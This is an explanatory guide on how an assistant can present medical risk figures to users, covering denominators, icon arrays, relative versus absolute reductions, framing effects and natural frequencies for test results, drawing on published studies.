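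The "1 in X" form also makes comparison awkward, because the larger number stands for the smaller risk. In our example the drug lowers the risk from 12 in 100 to 9 in 100, and it is easy to see that 3 fewer people in 100 have a heart attack. If the risks are written as "1 in 8" and "1 in 11", readers have to subtract fractions to find the change. Rounding also distorts the figures, since 1 in 8 is 12.5% and 1 in 11 is about 9.1%. The experimental evidence on comparison is weaker than the evidence on perceived size. In two highly credible findings, people identified the larger risk more reliably from counts with the same denominator, but two others showed no such advantage.

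The European scale uses ranges such as "up to 1 in 10". In the first part of the review, Ancker and colleagues report two findings in which people calculated more accurately from an exact rate than from such a range. An assistant that has a calculator's result should give that result without the range it falls into.

### Keeping the denominator and time span the same

If an assistant gives more than one probability, it should state them all out of the same number of people. The evidence for this is strong. In four findings, people compared two risks more accurately when the denominators matched. It is easier to see that one risk is double another from "25 in 1,000 and 50 in 1,000" than from "1 in 40 and 1 in 20".

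The best size for the denominator is less clear. People sometimes respond to the first number and neglect the second, so "120 in 1,000" could feel worse than "12 in 100", but the nine findings on this effect conflict. Bonner and colleagues say that people understand and remember denominators such as 100 more easily than 10,000.

Keeping denominators both small and matching is hard when one risk is tiny. If the heart drug has a dangerous side effect in 1 of every 10,000 people, a shared denominator turns the heart attack risk from 12 in 100 into 1,200 in 10,000. This looks clumsy but is probably the better choice when the user has to weigh the two risks, because the evidence for matching denominators is stronger than the evidence for small ones. If the user only wants the heart attack risk, 12 in 100 is enough.

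The assistant should also give risks over the same time span when users will compare them. Suppose the drug causes muscle pain in 1 of every 100 users each year. Next to a heart attack risk of 12 in 100 over ten years, that looks trivial. But if the yearly chance stays the same, the ten-year chance of at least one episode is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 in 100. The assistant should do this conversion for the user, but only where a constant yearly rate is a fair assumption, because many side effects appear in the first few months or not at all.

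Long intervals between cases can also make a danger seem remote. In one experiment, adding "1 case every 3,500 years" to a "1 in X" figure made the threat seem smaller and weakened people's intention to act, while adding a shorter interval had no effect.

An assistant should round the number. If a heart calculator returns 11.87%, "about 12 in 100" is easier to remember and doesn't imply more precision than the calculator has. In one large study, people remembered whole percentages best and did worse with each added decimal place, up to three. Extra digits also made a risk seem larger, and people trusted percentages most when they had no more than one decimal place.

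Some calculators convert the risk into a "heart age", so the 55-year-old might be told that his heart is 63. One highly credible finding is that people recalled a heart age better than percentages two weeks later. A heart age may also alarm people more, though the findings are split. Bonner and colleagues advise against using such ages in decision aids, because users can't tell how they relate to the actual chance of an event or to the effect of a treatment. There is also no single accepted way to calculate a heart age. It might suit a campaign to get people to a clinic, but it doesn't tell someone who asked what their chance of a heart attack is.

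### Showing the risk as a picture

An icon array for 12 in 100 looks like this:

```
● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ●
● ● ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
```

The 88 empty circles matter as much as the 12 filled ones. Some graphics show only the people who have the event, which here would be a row of 12 filled circles. Ancker and colleagues found ten comparisons of the two designs. In five highly credible findings, the row of affected people alone made the risk seem larger, and the other five showed no difference. Such a row can also hinder understanding. In two experiments, people answered questions about a probability less well when they saw the number with the row than when they saw the number alone.

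A full array is a safer addition to a count such as "12 in 100". In nine of ten findings, adding one changed neither how large the risk seemed nor how much it worried people. Replacing the number with an array tends to make the risk seem somewhat smaller. It is therefore better to show both, particularly since people calculate more accurately, on balance, from numbers combined with graphics than from either alone.

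People remember arrays of human figures better than arrays of blocks. They can also tell more easily which of two risks is larger when the shaded figures are grouped together instead of scattered. Scattering is meant to show that chance decides who is affected, but it makes the figures hard to count.

There is less evidence on bar charts. In two findings, people judged a risk to be larger from a bar chart than from an icon array. Studies disagree about which one people remember better, and bar charts labeled with their percentages seem to help with calculation. A bar that fills most of its frame because the scale stops at 15% leaves out the people who are unaffected, as a row of 12 circles does. Number lines on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the risk by ten, make risks seem larger than plain numbers do. Those graphics also showed the risks of other events for comparison,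 so the scale may not be the only cause.

*Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks* (Zikmund-Fisher, Witteman and colleagues, 2012) tested whether animation helps people compare risks, using 4,198 US adults recruited online. Participants imagined that they had thyroid cancer and chose between two equally effective radiation treatments. Both caused fatigue in 11% of patients, but one caused mouth and throat problems in 16% and the other in 14%. Each participant saw the risks in one of ten icon-array formats, two still and eight animated. In some animated versions the shaded icons appeared one by one, and in others they shuffled at random or settled into a group.

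No animated array did better than the still array with grouped icons, and most did worse. Only the animation in which grouped icons appeared one at a time did as well on every measure. Less numerate participants chose the better treatment about 75% of the time whichever version they saw. More numerate participants chose it about 85% of the time with the still grouped array, and their results varied much more with the format.

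*Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* sorts such graphics into four types: those that simulate the experience of chance events, those that show randomness, those that direct attention to one item at a time, and those that make people think harder about the information. There is no strong evidence that any of these improves comprehension, risk perception or behavior more than a still picture does. This may be because designers haven't yet tested the best versions, or because such graphics don't help.

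Fallon and colleagues showed medical and journalism students the same information about a heart attack and a preventive drug as percentages, counts and icon arrays. Icon arrays were the most popular format among both the medical students (56%) and the journalism students (40%). But the study measured preference, not understanding, and the review found no consistent preference for graphics over numbers across studies.

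### Adding labels, averages and stories

After getting an estimate, users often ask whether it is high. Weak evidence suggests that a label such as "high" helps people place themselves in a risk category. Labels can also change how people feel about the number. In one highly credible experiment, adding words such as "normal" or "positive" to a test result strengthened people's reactions in both directions. Bonner and colleagues describe a study in which people told that their breast cancer risk was above average were more inclined to choose treatment than people with the same risk who were told it was below average.

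An average given as a number is a better answer because it shows the user how big the difference is. Its effect on how large the risk seems is unclear because 15 findings conflict, but three findings showed no effect on people's intentions. The average has to come from a relevant group and cover the same event and time span as the user's estimate. Compared with all adults, almost anyone the 55-year-old's age would have a ten-year risk that looks "above average".

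Stories about individual patients are harder to justify. In three of four findings, anecdotes about people who had a side effect made that side effect seem more likely, even though the number was on the same page. Stories also changed what people intended to do in two of three findings. The exception was about whether to try recreational drugs, on which people may already have had firm views. In one experiment, people also answered questions about a probability less well when the mix of stories didn't match the true proportions, but another experiment found no such effect.

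An assistant that searches the web will easily find vivid accounts of heart attacks, because people who didn't have one rarely write about it. To match a risk of 12 in 100, it would need about seven stories of a decade without a heart attack for each story of a heart attack. It is simpler to leave the stories out, unless the user asks what a heart attack or a treatment is like. A story answers that question, but it doesn't show the odds.

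### Writing the estimate in a chat

Some assistants can draw a proper icon array, but a text message or a spoken reply can't include one. A grid of typed circles like the one above is a poor substitute in many settings. Its rows may break on a narrow screen, and screen-reading software may read out all 100 symbols to a blind user. Plain text can still describe the whole group by giving both parts, as in "about 12 will have a heart attack and about 88 will not". This also avoids presenting only the good or only the bad outcome, which can sway decisions.

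When the user wants only one estimate, the assistant can leave out the picture with little loss, because adding an icon array to a count rarely changes how big the risk seems. A picture may be more useful for comparing several risks. For these comparisons, the assistant can use a small table with the same denominator and time span for every risk, since people may find numbers more easily in a table than in a paragraph.

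Here is a poor answer to the 55-year-old's question:

> Your risk is moderate, roughly 1 in 8 (11.87%). Plenty of people your age feel fine until they have a heart attack, like a 54-year-old runner who was in the news last year.

The user can't tell what "moderate" means, and the two numbers don't match, because 1 in 8 is 12.5%. The decimals suggest more precision than the estimate has. The answer doesn't say what time span or group of people the risk applies to. The user will probably remember the runner's story longer than either number.

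A better answer uses the same estimate:

> Of 100 people of your age and sex with similar blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking history, about 12 will have a heart attack in the next 10 years and about 88 will not.

If the user then asks whether that is high, the assistant can give the rate for people of the same age and sex, also out of 100 and over 10 years. If the assistant also says "above average", the user can check this against the two numbers.

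## Showing how much an option changes the risk

Once the 55-year-old knows that about 12 in 100 people like him will have a heart attack in the next 10 years, he will probably ask whether a drug would help. The drug in the running example lowers the risk to 9 in 100. An assistant could describe that effect in any of these ways, and all of them would be correct:

| Format | What the assistant would write | Where the number comes from |
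|---|---|---|
| Relative risk reduction | "The drug cuts your risk by 25%" | 3 ÷ 12 |
| Absolute risk reduction | "The drug cuts your risk by 3 percentage points" | 12 − 9 |
| Two event rates | "12 in 100 have a heart attack without the drug and 9 in 100 with it" | Baseline risk, and risk on the drug |
| Number needed to treat (NNT) | "About 33 people have to take the drug for 10 years for one of them to avoid a heart attack" | 100 ÷ 3 |
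| Split of the whole group | "Of 100 people who take it, 88 would have been fine anyway, 3 are helped, and 9 have a heart attack regardless" | 100 − 12, 12 − 9, and 9 |
| Good outcome only | "The drug raises your chance of avoiding a heart attack from 88% to 91%" | 100 − 12, and 100 − 9 |

The split slightly understates the drug's benefit, because some of the 9 may have their heart attack later than they would have without the drug.

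### How the format changes what people choose

*The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) reports the trial closest to this example. It asked 2,978 adults, mostly from the United States and Norway, to imagine that they had high cholesterol and that their doctor had offered them a statin, a daily pill costing $50 a month. The 10-year risk of heart disease was 6%, and the statin cut it by 30%, so just under 2 people in 100 would benefit. Each participant saw this effect in one of six randomly assigned formats. Of those who saw the relative reduction, 74% chose the statin, compared with between 51% and 56% in the five groups that saw absolute formats, such as event rates or the NNT.

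That gap alone doesn't show which group decided better, so Carling and colleagues had participants rate, before seeing any numbers, how much they would mind heart disease, the cost and the daily pill. In every group, people who minded heart disease more than the cost and the pill were more likely to choose the statin, so people did act on their priorities. But whatever their priorities, they were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it after seeing the relative figure than after seeing an absolute one. Among people who minded the cost and the pill about as much as the disease, the shares were 66% and 46%. The choice was hypothetical and the participants were unusually well educated, with 63% reporting at least 17 years of schooling.

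*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Making Numbers Meaningful project, compiles 17 findings on how relative reductions affect people's intention to accept a treatment. The relative figure strengthened that intention in 14 findings and made no significant difference in three. The effect can persist when the relative figure appears beside absolute ones, so an assistant that gives both event rates and then adds "a 25% reduction" for completeness is likely to make the drug look better.

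Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (2011) pooled 35 studies of patients, members of the public and health professionals. The table shows standardised differences, meaning the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Comparison | Understanding | How big the benefit seems | Persuasiveness |
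|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction against absolute reduction | Same (0.02) | Relative seems bigger (0.41) | Relative persuades more (0.66) |
| Relative reduction against NNT | Relative is clearer (0.73) | Relative seems bigger (1.15) | Relative persuades more (0.65) |
| Absolute reduction against NNT | Absolute is clearer (0.42) | Absolute seems bigger (0.79) | Same (0.05) |

The tie on understanding may result from two opposite effects. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports weak evidence that people pick out the most effective of several treatments more easily from relative reductions, but work out the size of a benefit more accurately from a pair of event rates. It reports strong evidence that people calculate a difference more accurately from counts such as 12 in 100 than from percentages or "1 in X".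 It is better still for the assistant to do the subtraction and write "3 fewer".

The number needed to treat (NNT) does badly on almost every measure. A smaller NNT means a better drug, the reverse of what people expect, and comparing a benefit with a harm means comparing two different group sizes. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, a scoping review, describes a study in which 80% of participants agreed with the benefit of a drug whatever its NNT, which suggests that they learned little from the number about the size of the benefit. The review's summary of that study advises against using the NNT with the public. That advice seems to apply to assistants too, unless a user has seen an NNT elsewhere and asks what it means.

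The split of the whole group has been tested less, but it may change choices the most. *What do we know about communicating risk?* describes a study in which people with high blood pressure considered the same treatment in four formats. Hardly any would have refused it after seeing the relative reduction, compared with 23% after the absolute reduction, 32% after the NNT, and 56% after a statement of their personal probability of benefit, which is close to "3 are helped". Many people may assume that a preventive drug helps everyone who takes it. An assistant can use the split to correct that belief, but it is better to start with the two event rates, which show the benefit without emphasizing the 97 people in 100 who aren't helped.

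### Why "25% lower" means little without the baseline

Suppose a 35-year-old whose 10-year risk of a heart attack is 12 in 1,000 asks about the same drug. A 25% reduction would lower his risk to 9 in 1,000, so the drug would prevent 3 heart attacks in 1,000 people like him, compared with 30 in 1,000 people like the 55-year-old. Both men could read the same headline, "cuts heart attacks by a quarter", but the younger one would get a tenth of the benefit for the same cost and much the same side effects.

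Readers who see only a relative risk have to guess the baseline. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) measured how well they guess in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, using a March 2019 story on the BBC News website about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some readers were told that eating mushrooms lowered the chance of impairment by 50%, and others that it lowered the chance from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. In a follow-up survey of 1,093 readers, those who had seen only "50%" gave median estimates of 17 in 100 and 9 in 100 for the two risks, close to the actual figures. Individual estimates were much less accurate, with a median error of 11 percentage points on the higher risk and 6 on the lower. Readers who had seen the absolute risks typically remembered both numbers exactly.

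Unsurprisingly, people remember a number better than they can guess it. The more useful result is that readers found the absolute version just as interesting and easy to understand. About 80% of the participants had a degree, so a broader public might guess less accurately.

Giving users the baseline risk and the relative reduction isn't enough, because many people combine them incorrectly. In *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding*, dentists learned that 4% of untreated patients would lose several teeth and that treatment cut this risk by 25%, which means 1 patient in 100 benefits. Many thought 25 in 100 would. Farmer and colleagues cite a study in which only 28% of patients could identify a medicine's absolute benefit from a baseline risk and a relative change.

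In *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions* (2008), Sorensen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues found that the size of a relative risk reduction hardly affected whether people would take a drug. They asked 1,519 Danes aged 40 and over whether they would take a daily drug that lowered their risk of a heart attack by 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% or 60%. For a 10% reduction, 49% accepted, and for each larger reduction 58% to 60% did. About half the participants were also told that 10 in 1,000 patients like them would die of a heart attack within three years. If the drug cut deaths by the same percentage as heart attacks, a 10% reduction would prevent 1 death per 1,000 of these patients and a 60% reduction would prevent 6. Yet 57% of those who were told the baseline risk accepted the drug, compared with 58% of those who weren't.

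An assistant will often find only the relative risk reduction. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, reviews have found that only 8–20% of trial reports give both absolute and relative effects. The assistant can then take the person's baseline risk from a risk calculator and work out their risk with the drug. If the baseline is 12 in 100 and the drug lowers risk by 25%, the new risk is 12 in 100 × (1 − 0.25) = 9 in 100. This assumes that the drug lowers the person's risk by the same proportion as it did for the trial's participants. That is usually safer than assuming the same absolute reduction, which varies more between groups of patients. The trial and the calculator must also measure the same event, because a drug that prevents 25% of heart attacks and strokes combined may prevent a different share of heart attacks alone.

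### Listing benefits and harms together

Now suppose that the drug also causes some cases of diabetes, so that 5 in 100 people develop it within 10 years instead of 4 in 100. An assistant could describe these effects in two ways:

- "It cuts your risk of a heart attack by 25%, and 1 extra person in 100 gets diabetes."
- "It prevents 3 heart attacks in every 100 people, but it raises your risk of diabetes by 25%."

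Both sentences are accurate, but they would probably lead many people to opposite choices, because each uses the relative figure for the side it favors. The main reason Cochrane gives for not reporting relative figures alone is that they don't allow a fair comparison of benefits and harms.

As with any comparison of risks, the denominator and time span should stay the same throughout. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, also advise giving the absolute risks together with the change if possible. A small table does all of this:

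| Of 100 people like you, over 10 years | Without the drug | With the drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a heart attack | 12 | 9 | 3 fewer |
| Develop diabetes | 4 | 5 | 1 more |

Below the table, the assistant should mention whatever doesn't fit into it, such as the daily pill, the cost and the check-ups. It shouldn't subtract 1 from 3 and report a net gain of 2, because that treats a heart attack and a case of diabetes as equally bad, and the user should decide how to weigh them.

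Assistants should give the risk of a harm both with and without the option, just as they should for a benefit. If 30 in 100 people report muscle pain on a drug and 29 in 100 report it without the drug, the drug adds 1 case per 100 people. Saying only that "30% of users get muscle pain" makes the drug look thirty times as likely to cause muscle pain as it is.

Smaller differences in wording can also bias the comparison. Benda and colleagues found moderate evidence that people worry less about a side effect when they read a baseline and "3 more people out of 100" than when they read "10 in 100" and "13 in 100". An assistant that describes harms as increments and benefits as pairs of rates would therefore make the drug look slightly better. The table above avoids this by giving both formats in every row. Success stories, remarks such as "most people like you choose this", and pictures that show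 only the people affected all strengthen people's intentions. A pair of full icon arrays may also do so compared with numbers alone, so the assistant should draw arrays for both benefits and harms or for neither.

People are most likely to choose treatment when they are given no numbers. In a second trial, reported in *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions*, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2010) asked 1,528 Norwegians whether they would take a drug for high blood pressure. Of those who had read nothing about its advantages or disadvantages, 80% said yes, the highest share of any group. A user is in much the same position when an assistant replies "you should consider a blood pressure drug" and gives no figures.

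### Describing the good outcome or the bad one

The last row of the first table in this section uses gain framing, in which the chance of avoiding a heart attack rises from 88% to 91%. Loss framing describes the same change as a fall in the chance of having one, from 12% to 9%. The loss version sounds more impressive, probably partly because people compare the change with the number beside it, and 3 points is a quarter of 12 but only about 3% of 88.

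In a 2010 trial by Carling and colleagues, participants imagined being a 40-year-old man whose 10-year risk of heart disease or stroke was 70 in 1,000, which a drug would reduce by 20%, to 56 in 1,000. Of those shown how many people would get the disease, 66% chose the drug, compared with 56% of those shown how many would avoid it (the gain version). Everyone then saw all the versions along with fuller information about high blood pressure, and the share who would take the drug fell to 47%. The gain version had come closest to these better-informed choices. This doesn't make gain framing more accurate in general, because the benefit was small, and a format that makes a benefit look small would match those choices well.

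The first version people saw still seemed to affect their choice after they had seen the rest. On the second decision, 40% of those who started with the gain version chose the drug, compared with 46% of those who started with the loss version and 53% of those who started with no information. An assistant should therefore give both the gain and loss versions in its first answer.

Across the studies that Benda and colleagues reviewed, loss framing generally makes a treatment's benefit more attractive. This effect can reverse when one option is certain and the other is a gamble. *Changing tracks* describes Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment, in which people chose between a programme with a certain result and one with an uncertain result to fight a deadly disease. 72% chose the certain programme when the descriptions counted lives saved, but 78% chose the uncertain one when they counted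 lives lost.

Framing can have the opposite effect in choices about surgery. Benda and colleagues give the example of choosing between radiation, which everyone survives but which adds only about a year of life, and an operation that kills some patients and gives the rest about five years. People find the operation more attractive when they read how many patients survive it. The wording here changes how dangerous the risky option looks, while in the disease example it also changes how the certain option looks. Because the effect of framing depends on such details, an assistant can't correct for it by always using the same frame.

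The usual way to avoid one-sided framing is to give both the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't, as in "9 in 100 have a heart attack and 91 do not". The decision aid standards listed in *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* recommend this, and the evidence for it is encouraging but thin. In one highly credible experiment, people picked the best treatment more reliably when they saw death rates, alone or with survival rates, than when they saw survival rates alone. But the choices people make after seeing both don't always fall halfway between those they make after seeing only one. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both survival and death rates leaned towards surgery, as did those who saw only survival rates. The main reason to give both is that the user gets the number a one-sided answer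 would leave out.

Most of this research concerns imagined choices, but Bösch, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied real ones in *Causal machine learning reveals heterogeneous effects of loss versus gain framing*. They sent 41,207 customers of a European pension company reminders that stressed either what they could gain by saving more or what they would lose by not doing so. On average, the two versions worked about equally well. In the second of two experiments, the quarter of customers whom their model predicted would respond best to loss wording were an estimated 9.4 percentage points more likely to pay in after seeing it than after seeing gain wording. For the quarter predicted to respond worst to it, loss wording lowered the chance by an estimated 8.4 points. The messages differed in emphasis and color and didn't restate any odds, so they are only loosely comparable with the medical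 trials. The company could use such predictions to send each customer the more effective wording. An assistant that did the same with a health risk would be choosing the wording to get a particular decision, which is hard to reconcile with helping the user decide.

### When a relative figure seems more useful

Some people defend relative figures because absolute ones make worthwhile protection look pointless. If a vaccine lowers a risk from 4 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, both numbers look like zero to most readers, but "halves your risk" at least shows that the vaccine works. A government may find the vaccine well worth buying, because it would prevent 1,000 cases in a country of 50 million people.

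But that count of 1,000 is itself an absolute figure, and it is a better argument for the vaccine than "halves". The benefit to one person is still 2 in 100,000, and people can reasonably ask whether that is worth a free injection, or a costly drug with side effects. Relative figures can also rank options wrongly when their baseline risks differ. The vaccine's 50% reduction looks better than the heart drug's 25%, although the heart drug prevents 3,000 heart attacks in every 100,000 people like the 55-year-old.

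Relative reductions are easier to justify when a user is comparing two treatments for the same risk, and the weak evidence in their favor comes from such comparisons. Both treatments share a baseline, so the one with the larger relative reduction also has the larger absolute reduction. An assistant can get the same advantage by giving the event rate for each treatment and saying which is lower.

Absolute figures can also encourage people to accept treatment. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (Nguyen, 2026) cites a recent study in which patients accepted bone-strengthening treatment more often after seeing their own absolute risk reduction. Those treatments lower the risk of a fracture by 30–70%, and the patients who need them often start from a high baseline, so the absolute benefit can be large. Someone who would benefit only slightly may well decline after seeing the figure, and that can be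 a sound decision.

The objection about lifetime risk is stronger, because a 10-year estimate can badly understate what a young person stands to gain. The 35-year-old's risk of 12 in 1,000 looks trivial, but his lifetime risk might be 32 in 100. If he took the drug for life and it kept its full effect, a 25% reduction would lower that to 24 in 100. He needs an absolute figure over a longer time, since the relative reduction is 25% for both periods. The assistant could give both figures: "Over the next 10 years the drug would prevent about 3 heart attacks in 1,000 people like you. Over a lifetime it might prevent about 80 in 1,000."

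The lifetime figure needs the word "might" because most trials last only a few years and the figure assumes that the benefit continues for decades. The assistant would also need to describe the harms and burdens over a lifetime, including taking a pill every day for perhaps 50 years. Benda and colleagues found only one study of which time span people prefer for treatment effects, and its participants chose lifetime risk over 10-year or 20-year figures. Research has not yet established whether the longer span leads to better decisions.

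## Explaining what a test result means for the person

Unlike the 55-year-old, who asked about the next ten years, a user who writes "My test was positive, what is my risk?" wants to know the chance that they already have the disease. That chance depends on three numbers, which most people, including many doctors, combine incorrectly.

Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people have a disease, and a screening test detects 9 of those 10. About 89 (9%) of the 990 people without the disease also test positive. That makes about 98 positive results, 9 of them from people who have the disease, so a person who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having it.

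These nested counts are natural frequencies, and a tree makes the nesting visible:

```
                  1,000 people
                 /            \
            10 ill            990 not ill
           /      \           /         \
          9        1         89         901
      positive  negative  positive   negative
```

The tree also answers the person whose test was negative. Of 902 people with a negative result, 1 is ill.

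### The same facts as percentages

A leaflet would probably state that 1% of people have the disease and that the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 91%. Sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, so a specificity of 91% means that 9% of them get a false alarm. All these test figures are conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one thing given another. Bayes' theorem turns them into the figure the user wants:

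P(ill, given a positive test) = (0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0981 ≈ 9%

Of every 1,000 people tested, 9 have the disease and test positive (0.009), and about 98 test positive in total (0.0981). Dividing the first number by the second gives the positive predictive value, the share of people with a positive result who have the disease, here about 9 in 98. The negative predictive value is the share of people with a negative result who don't have the disease, here 901 in 902.

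"90% of ill people test positive" sounds like "90% of people who test positive are ill", but the first describes people who are ill and the second describes people who test positive. Most professional basketball players are tall, but very few tall people are professional basketball players. *Knowledge translation of prediction rules* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2021) cites evidence that health professionals also confuse the two percentages. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, only about 7% of those with a positive result have it, yet physicians asked for that figure often give the 80% sensitivity instead.

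Someone who answers "90%" has ignored the base rate, or baseline risk before the test, which is only 10 in 1,000 here. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect. In *The effect of changing disease risk on clinical reasoning*, both doctors and non-doctors overestimated the chance of disease after a test, and the error grew as the disease became rarer. Most of the error came from misusing the baseline risk rather than misjudging the test.

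When researchers planned a survey for *Preferences for multi-cancer tests (MCTs) in primary care*, four members of the public found sensitivity and specificity hard to understand however the team explained them. They found the "accuracy" of a positive or negative test easier. That is a very small group, but an assistant loses nothing by leaving out the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity". It also shouldn't give a predictive value alone because, as Hemming and Taljaard point out, that leaves out the underlying risk, which natural frequencies include.

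### How much natural frequencies help

McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, combined 90 effects from 30 papers that compared conditional probabilities with natural frequencies. According to Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, that meta-analysis found that on average 4% of people reach the correct answer when given conditional probabilities and 24% when given natural frequencies. People are therefore six times as likely to answer correctly with natural frequencies, but about three quarters still get the answer wrong.

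The average doesn't show the large differences between groups. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* tested medical students on four problems, some with more than one test result. *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* used stories about screening in pregnancy, and *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* compared plain text with tree diagrams. The largest of these projects, *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024), included seven experiments with 4,909 adults from the general population.

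| Study | Correct with percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis (McDowell and Jacobs) | 4% | 24% |
| Medical students | 7% | 45% |
| Prenatal screening | Almost nobody | Almost 30% |
| Text only, in the study of trees | 6% | 42% |
| Tree diagram only, in the same study | 22% | 60% |
| General public, usual wording (Sirota and colleagues) | 0.5–3.4% | 1–4% |
| General public, improved wording (Sirota and colleagues) | Not tested | 10–28% |

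The tree helped with both formats, which fits McDowell and Jacobs's finding that natural frequencies have a smaller advantage when both versions include a picture. People did best with a tree of counts, and they also spent less time on the problem than people who read the counts as text (a median of about 3 minutes, compared with 4½).

For an assistant that serves the public, the bottom two rows are probably the most relevant, because medical students are used to numbers. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, found in a study of 342 college students that natural frequencies helped mainly those with strong number skills. Sirota and colleagues also cite a study in which natural frequencies didn't help pregnant women, their companions or midwives interpret a screening test for Down syndrome, and no midwife got the answer right.

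The Making Numbers Meaningful project, which supplied much of the evidence on other formats, hasn't yet settled this question. Its 2025 paper *How Synthesis Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format* (Benda, Sharma and colleagues) covers tasks that combine several probabilities and is separate from its work on test results. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker wrote in early 2025 that an article on test results was still in development. The case for natural frequencies therefore rests on the meta-analysis and individual experiments, which the project had not graded.

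### Why most people still get it wrong

Weber and colleagues found that many people given natural frequencies converted them back into percentages and then had to use the long formula. They attribute this to schooling, since German textbooks teach students to solve such problems with probabilities, and people tend to apply a method they know even when an easier one is available.

Many participants in Sirota and colleagues' first experiment made a different mistake. The correct answer was 95 in 5,045, or 1.9%. Of the 198 participants who read natural frequencies in the usual wording, 84 gave an answer between 1% and 2%, but 70 of those 84 had only repeated the base rate, the 100 in 10,000 people who had the disease, as if the positive test were irrelevant. Presenting risks as counts can therefore lead people to ignore the test result instead of the base rate.

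Part of the difficulty comes from the wording. The usual version uses phrases such as "12 of every 15 such women", which leave the reader to work out who "such women" are. The team's improved version names the group each time, links the two kinds of positive result with the phrase "In addition to those 12 women", and asks for the number who are ill "out of" those who tested positive. In the experiment that tested these changes separately and together, correct answers rose from 2% to 6% with the new question alone, to 11% with the new description alone, and to 21% with both. When participants got the arithmetic without the story, 87% solved it, so most people can do the sum but can't extract it from the text.

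Counts must also come from one group. Separate restatements of each percentage, such as "1 in 100 people have the disease, 90 in 100 ill people test positive, and 9 in 100 people without it test positive," are called normalised frequencies. They look like natural frequencies, but readers can't add the 90 to the 9 because they come from groups of very different sizes. With improved wording in both versions, 4% of participants solved the problem with normalised frequencies and 23% with natural ones. The usual advice to keep the denominator the same therefore doesn't apply here, and the assistant should start with 1,000 people and let the later groups be 10, 990 and 98.

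Psychologists disagree about why natural frequencies help. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) describes two main accounts. One is that people learned from counted experiences long before anyone invented percentages, so their minds handle counts better. The other is that counts help only because they show which group lies inside which. Normalised frequencies fail to help, which shows that counts alone aren't enough. This doesn't refute the first account, because that account also concerns counts from a single group. Both accounts lead to much the same text when someone writes an explanation.

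All these experiments asked people to work out the answer themselves, which an assistant's user doesn't have to do. The low scores strongly support finishing the calculation and saying "9 in 98", but they are weaker evidence that people can't follow an answer once they have it. The counts behind that answer are still worth including, because a user who has read that the test is "90% accurate" may not believe 9% without seeing the 89 false alarms. The assistant also can't rely on users to notice when an explanation has failed. In the prenatal study, people rated percentages just as useful as natural frequencies, although almost nobody who saw the percentages got the answer right.

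### The same result means different things for different people

If the disease is more common among people like the user, a positive result is more likely to be right. This table keeps the test the same and changes only the baseline risk:

| Baseline risk | Ill people who test positive | Others who test positive | Ill, of all with a positive result | Ill, of all with a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
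| 10 in 1,000 | 9 | 89 | 9 in 98 (9%) | 1 in 902 (0.1%) |
| 50 in 1,000 | 45 | 86 | 45 in 131 (34%) | 5 in 869 (0.6%) |
| 200 in 1,000 | 180 | 72 | 180 in 252 (71%) | 20 in 748 (3%) |
| 500 in 1,000 | 450 | 45 | 450 in 495 (91%) | 50 in 505 (10%) |

In the last row, "90% of positives are ill" is about right. That may be one reason the confusion survives among specialists, who mostly see patients whose symptoms already point to the disease. A negative result becomes less reassuring as the baseline risk rises. At 10 in 1,000 it is very reassuring, but at 500 in 1,000 one person in ten with a negative result is ill. The table assumes that the test performs equally well in every group, which is only roughly true because many tests detect advanced disease more easily than early disease.

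A positive result can leave a condition unlikely even when a doctor had a reason to order the test. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* works through a suspected fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. If the chance of a fracture is 5% before a CT scan with 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity, a positive scan raises it to only about 15%.

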